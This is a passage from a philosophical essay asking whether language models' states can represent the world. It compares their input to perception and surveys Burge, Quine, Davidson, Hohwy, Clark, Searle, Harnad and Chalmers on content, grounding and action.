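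The brain combines the retinal image with other evidence, such as the difference between the two eyes' views, and with assumptions about what scenes are usually like. When an assumption is false, people misperceive. An Ames room has a slanted back wall but looks rectangular through a peephole, so a person who walks from one corner to the other seems to grow or shrink.

The moves and rules of Othello determine the board, but the image and the laws of optics don't determine the scene. Only the perceiver's estimate of the scene is a function of the input, as the belief about the two coins is.

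A defender of the objection could argue from this difference that the objection applies only to states that the input determines. It would then not apply to vision, and the parity argument would fail.

This narrower objection does not apply to a chess network's estimate of the players' strength, or to most of what a model might represent about the people and places in ordinary text. It also has an odd consequence. Suppose someone looks at the post with one eye and is unsure of its size. She then opens the other eye, walks around the post and measures it, until only one scene fits all her evidence. The objection implies that what she saw was about the post while her evidence was poor, but stopped being about it once her evidence was complete.

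So perception can't get its content from the gap between image and scene. The gap does make the content easier to recognize, because a perceiver can be wrong about the scene even when her estimate fits the image perfectly.

### What constancy adds

The philosopher Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), distinguishes representing something from merely registering stimulation. A single-celled organism that swims toward light has states that correlate with the light and help it survive. Burge argues that biologists can explain these states without treating them as accurate or inaccurate representations. He holds that perception begins with *perceptual constancies*, capacities to represent a feature of the environment as the same while the stimulation varies.

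Suppose white paper reflects 80% of the light that falls on it and a dark grey card reflects 8%. In a dim room with 100 units of light, the paper reflects 80 units. In sunlight, with 1,000 units, the card also reflects 80, while the paper reflects 800. A state that followed only the amount of light reaching the eye would group the paper in the dim room with the card in sunlight. But people usually see the paper as white in both places and the card as dark grey. Their perception follows the surface, even though their only information about it is the light reaching the eye.

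Researchers can look for something similar in a language model by changing the words while keeping the subject the same. The results so far are mixed. Othello-GPT usually treated different openings alike when they led to the same board, but GPT-4's answers about balancing a ball on a box changed when "sphere" and "cube" replaced "ball" and "box" in the question.

For Burge, treating different stimulation alike isn't always a constancy, and perception also requires suitable causal relations with the environment. A network that passed every test of this kind wouldn't be a perceiver by his standard. But its states would depend on something other than the wording, which would be a reason not to call them mere form.

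### Rabbits and warthogs

Philosophers have also disagreed about whether proximal stimulation or distal causes fix what people's words mean. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Quine defines the *stimulus meaning* of "Gavagai" by the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to accept or reject it. He locates these stimulations at the sense organs, because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt acceptance too.

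Donald Davidson objected to this in "Meaning, Truth and Evidence" (1990). He imagined a man in whom a passing warthog causes the pattern of stimulation that a rabbit causes in other people. The man says "Gavagai" whenever a warthog passes. A linguist who translates by matching stimulations would conclude that the man believes he is seeing a rabbit and is wrong every time. Davidson thought it more sensible to conclude that the man's word means "warthog", because warthogs regularly prompt him to say it.

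Quine later gave up the idea that translators should match one person's nerve endings with another's. He still located stimulation at the nerve endings, because he wanted to explain how people get from sensory evidence to theories. Even on his earlier view, a speaker wasn't talking about his own eyes. Quine's account of evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that a model whose evidence consists of symbols can only represent symbols.

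Davidson's view gives little support, though, to the claim that a language model's states have content. What the speaker says has many causes, including the rabbit, the light it reflects and its parents. Davidson argued that the rabbit counts as the relevant cause because two people respond to it and to each other's responses. A network that learns from a fixed collection of text has no such exchange with anyone. Davidson's followers could therefore deny that its states have content, but they would do so because it lacks this exchange, not because its states are functions of its input.

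### The brain behind a boundary

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy's theory of perception makes the brain look especially similar to a language model. In *The Predictive Mind* (2013) and "The Self-Evidencing Brain" (2016), he describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and using the errors to revise its model of the world. He argues that this creates an *evidentiary boundary*, and that everything beyond it is a hidden cause the brain has to infer from the signals that cross the boundary.

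Hohwy thus accepts that much of what the objection emphasizes about language models is also true of the brain, but he still holds that the brain's model represents the world. Whether the brain works mainly by prediction is disputed, but if it does, neither the prediction nor the boundary prevents its states from having content.

Andy Clark also thinks that brains predict their input, but in "Busting Out" (2017) he denies that this shuts the mind off from the world. One of his examples is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. The fielder doesn't have to work out where it will land. If he is already in the right place and air resistance is ignored, then t seconds after the hit the ball's height is ½gt(T − t) and its horizontal distance from him is v(T − t). Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the length of the flight and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent of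 the angle at which he has to look up is the height divided by the distance, or

gt / 2v.

When a fielder is on course to catch a fly ball, the tangent of his angle of gaze to the ball increases at a constant rate. If it starts increasing faster, the ball will go over his head and he should run back. If it increases more slowly, he should run forward. By moving so that the rate stays constant, he reaches the ball without calculating its path.

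Clark concludes that the senses let people stay in touch with things as they act, as well as supplying evidence for an internal reconstruction of the world. Hohwy can reply that the fielder still learns about the ball only through signals at his eyes. On either view, his perception can be about the ball. But the fielder differs from a network trained on stored text because his movements change what he sees next.

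### A camera for the Chinese Room

If perception makes the difference, one could give a computer a camera. John Searle considered this proposal in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). In his *Chinese Room* thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write sensible replies to Chinese messages. Searle argued that neither the man nor a computer running a program understands the messages. According to the *robot reply*, the symbols would have meaning if the computer controlled a robot with sensors.

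Searle answered that signals from a camera would reach the man as just more symbols. Gubelmann (2024) restates this point in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, saying it makes no difference whether input the man doesn't understand arrives on paper or as sensory signals.

The parity argument starts from the content of perception and concludes that a state can have content even if it is a function of the input. Searle argues instead that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and that adding sensory input wouldn't help. Someone who accepts his argument can't say that a text-trained model lacks content *because* its input is text, since a robot with excellent cameras would lack it too.

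Searle avoids denying content to people by holding that brains have causal powers that running a program doesn't provide. That may be right, but his claim doesn't depend on what input the program or brain receives. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree with him. They argue that connecting the word "football" to stored images of footballs only connects one internal representation with another, so it doesn't explain how either is about footballs.

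### Contact and action

Critics can accept the parity argument and still point to other differences between perceivers and language models, most obviously direct contact with things. According to *Machines of Meaning* (2024), most approaches to grounding, or connecting symbols to the world, require causal connections that let a system interact with its environment without an outside observer in between. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) illustrates this worry with apples. A model trained only on language has never tasted or touched an apple and can't sort apples from oranges, so it is hard to see how its word "apple" could refer to apples.

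People also talk about many things they have never touched. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention enriched uranium, which most people know only from what others have said or written. If these people can refer to uranium because a chain of testimony connects them to others who have handled it, a language model might be another link in that chain.

However, people who read about uranium have handled metal and stones, whereas a text-trained model has no direct contact with anything it reads about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *Language Writ Large* (2024) explains that a definition can pass on a new category only to someone who already knows the features it mentions. So the uranium example shows only that individual words can do without direct contact, not that a whole vocabulary can.

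*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) similarly holds that the senses supply the content of words, so a model without sensors can only infer the content of each vocabulary entry from neighbouring entries. This may well be a serious limitation. But inferring something doesn't by itself prevent a state from being about it, since people also have to infer the size of a distant post when they see one.

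Another difference is action. *Meaning Versus Information, Prediction Versus Memory, and Question Versus Answer* (2021) uses the example of someone in a closed room trying to work out what a set of blinking lights means, and argues that the person can do this only by acting from inside. Suppose one light is on whenever a camera outside points at a diagonal line. If moving the camera diagonally keeps the light on and moving it sideways turns it off, the person has learned something about the light that they could not have learned by watching it.

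Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked around and its movements carried the other in a gondola. Both kittens got much the same visual stimulation, but only the active ones developed normal visually guided behaviour, such as stretching out a paw when nearing a surface. The passive kittens recovered after a few days of moving freely in the light. The experiment shows that action helps animals learn to use vision, but it doesn't show that the passive kittens' vision represented nothing.

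Next-token training involves no such action, because the text stays the same whatever the network predicts. But a trained model that runs a program and reads the error message does get a response to what it did. If action is what is missing, some models lack it because of how they learn and work, which developers can change.

### What a state is for

Evolution might give perceptual states a standard of correctness that a language model's states lack. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges, but on many theories, natural selection also favoured these neurons because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is then their function, and firing when there is no edge is an error. For next-token prediction, the only obvious error is predicting the wrong token.

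But natural selection, too, favours accuracy only when it helps an animal survive and reproduce. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. If neurons can acquire the function of detecting edges because this helps an animal survive, activations might acquire the function of tracking a board because this helps a network predict. Burge would reject both explanations. He argues that biological function can't explain representation, because being useful is different from being accurate.

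Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own case for language models mainly on training that rewards honest answers. Williams also thought such training could give a model the task of answering truthfully. False answers would then be misrepresentations. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If Poland moved its capital, as in the example, and the raters all thought it was still Warsaw, they would reward the false answer. One could therefore say the model's function is to satisfy the raters.

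### Other people's minds

Unlike the light from a tree, a sentence about the tree depends on what somebody noticed, believed and thought worth writing down. If every writer makes the same mistake, the model learns it.

Learning about the world through other people's writing also has an advantage, because writers have already solved many inverse problems. An image leaves open whether a post is one metre tall or two, but a sentence can state its height. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text with working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. This is possible because gravity produced the movement. Similarly, human concepts produced the text, so it contains clues to how those concepts are related. They regard reference as one optional part of a word's meaning, and see no reason to assume that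 a system with a single kind of input has no meanings.

A critic may still wonder whether a model represents trees or only what people write and believe about them. Stories in which someone has a false belief help separate the two. Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, that Alice had put her glasses in a drawer and that Bob had secretly moved them under a sofa cushion. When he asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer, but that Bob had hidden them under the cushion. This answer distinguishes where the glasses are from where Alice thinks they are, but it is weak evidence of a general ability because it comes from a single conversation about a familiar kind of story.

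### Thinking without senses

Perhaps having senses at all matters more than any of these differences. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) examines an argument that language models can't think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He counts as a sense anything that provides input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation, so text input qualifies, though it doesn't on stricter definitions.

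Chalmers's main reply is that thought doesn't require senses. He imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that has never had senses or even mental images but can prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and he argues that we should accept what seems conceivable as possible unless there is a specific reason not to. One such reason would be that every concept consists partly of sensory representations. He thinks this is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

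Thinking about numbers is very different from thinking about coconuts, so Chalmers adds the ability to understand and produce language. This *pure thinker/talker* might receive many sentences about Barack Obama and begin to think about him, as people do when they read about someone in a newspaper. Its word "Obama" would refer to him because the community's use of the name goes back to him. In the same way, two physically identical thinker/talkers could use "water" to refer to different liquids if they lived in communities whose lakes contained different liquids.

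Chalmers describes his arguments as quick and far from conclusive. People disagree about how much one can learn from what is conceivable. Harnad could also object that a being with no other contact with the world can't join a linguistic community merely by receiving its sentences. Chalmers accepts that such a being would have only a partial grasp of colours, of bodily actions like dancing, and arguably of space.

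The writer Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, shows how useful a partial grasp can be. In a passage that Agüera y Arcas quotes, she associates pink with a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze, and distinguishes the red of warm blood from the red of hell. But she could feel cheeks and breezes, and Chalmers notes that she wasn't born deaf or blind. Her example supports the idea that people can learn about colour through language and the other senses, but it can't show what they could learn from language alone.

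Chalmers argues only that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove they can't think. The parity argument is similarly limited. A photographer's view of a landscape and the reading on her light meter are both functions of the light that reaches them. Her view shows that such a function can have content, but not that the meter sees anything.
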